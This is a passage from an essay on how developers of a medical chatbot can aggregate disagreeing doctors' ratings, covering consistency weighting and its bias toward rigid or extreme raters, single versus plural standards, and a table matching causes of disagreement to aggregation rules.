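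No policy will cover every case. Jafari and colleagues recommend more cautious behaviour or human review when experts strongly disagree. This makes sense for rare and dangerous cases, but it would be unworkable as a general rule because experts disagree so often and some of their disagreement is noise. Caution can also do harm. If a chatbot ends a conversation and gives out a telephone number, someone who has no other support may be left without help. And the human reviewer may share Abara's view or Brandt's, so unless the developer gives her a written policy to apply, the choice will depend on who is on duty.

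### Should steadier experts count for more?

If doctors share a standard and differ only in how noisy they are, the steadier ones should have more influence. Suppose the noise in two doctors' scores has variances of 0.25 and 1.00. The noise variance of their plain average is 0.31, which is worse than relying on the steadier doctor alone. If the developer weights each doctor by the inverse of her variance, 80% to 20%, it falls to 0.20. For independent votes, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *p* is

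ln(p / (1 − p))

By this formula, one doctor who is right 95% of the time outweighs four who are right 65% of the time.

Problems arise when a developer uses self-agreement to measure accuracy. Suppose one doctor picks the answer that recommends an appointment 99% of the time. Three colleagues weigh the danger against needless fear and follow their preferences 70% of the time on difficult pairs. The formula gives the rigid doctor a weight of 4.6 and each colleague 0.85, so she outvotes all three together.

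Extreme views get a similar advantage. In an earlier example, Abara's predicted scores for two answers were 3.0 and 3.1, and Brandt's were 4.0 and 2.1. If noise in the difference has a standard deviation of one point for both doctors, Abara follows her preference 54% of the time and Brandt follows hers 97% of the time. Brandt's vote would then count 22 times as much, even though the two are equally noisy. Filtering has the same effect, more crudely. The filter that changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts in the PluriHarms data also changed the balance between strict and permissive raters.

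Defenders of consistency weighting can reasonably reply that unstable answers carry little information about anyone's values. Abara barely prefers either answer in this pair, so she loses almost nothing if Brandt decides. This argument is convincing for a single pair on which a doctor is nearly indifferent, but it doesn't justify giving each doctor one weight for everything, because Abara would then lose influence on the pairs where she has firm views. It also doesn't quite fit a doctor torn between two serious concerns, because her other ratings still show how she trades them off.

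It is fairer to use consistency to decide how many ratings each doctor gives. The developer can collect enough from each doctor to estimate her weights precisely, and count every doctor's estimated policy equally. This costs more, because a doctor with four times the noise variance has to rate about four times as many answers. If a doctor chooses almost at random even when one answer recommends a dangerous dose, the developer can drop her without losing a point of view.

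### One standard or several

The case for a single standard is strong in medicine. People with the same symptoms should get the same advice, and a patient who hears "see a doctor today" and then "rest at home" has reason to distrust both. A developer can test one written policy thoroughly before release, and regulators or injured patients can hold the developer to it. If a chatbot instead offers several outlooks, each has to be safe, and a user who wants permission to ignore a symptom can keep asking until she gets it.

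Yet a single standard would settle, for millions of people at once, a question that the profession has left open. A chatbot's bad judgment affects far more people than one doctor's does. If later evidence supports the minority, a developer who kept only majority labels will have no record of the minority's labels. Any standard will also harm some people more than others. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict limits on a mental health chatbot may drive away people with no other help, and permissive ones may fail someone in a crisis.

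Much of this conflict goes away if the developer decides separately what the data should preserve and what the chatbot should do. The developer can keep every doctor's ratings under that doctor's name or code, train the chatbot on one published policy, and revise the policy when evidence or opinion changes. For a sudden, severe headache, the policy should be the same for everyone. When the danger is small and the doctors differ over whether it justifies an appointment, the chatbot can explain the risk, say that doctors disagree, and ask the patient, who bears the risk, to decide whether to make one.

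### From diagnosis to rule

Jafari and colleagues advise developers to measure agreement on each criterion, use standard aggregation where it is adequate and look for alternatives elsewhere. That advice would be wrong for a criterion where the disagreement is noise, because low agreement is then a reason to average more ratings rather than look for an alternative. The table therefore starts from the cause of the disagreement.

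| Diagnosis | Typical evidence | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a shared standard | Raters contradict themselves about as often as each other | Average the scores or train on every vote, and add raters |
| Level difference | One rater is higher or lower by about the same amount on everything | Subtract each rater's average or use comparisons |
| Misread criterion | The gap closes when the wording changes | Reword the criterion and collect new ratings |
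| Factual error | The gap closes when raters see the evidence | Correct the fact and collect new ratings |
| Different imagined users | The gap closes when the prompt gives more detail | Add the detail, or train the chatbot to ask for it |
| Near-tie | A rater wavers on this pair but is steady on clearer ones | Record a tie, with half a win for each answer |
| Value difference over style or other low-stakes matters | The gap survives shared facts and a later private rating | Let users choose, or adapt to groups |
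| Value difference with serious consequences | The same, on questions where a bad answer could injure someone | Write an explicit policy, publish the trade-off and send uncovered cases to human review |
| Value outside professional standards | A stable view that the profession clearly rules out | Exclude it and record the reason |
| Unknown cause | One rating per rater and no further tests | Keep individual ratings, treat any average as provisional and collect repeats |
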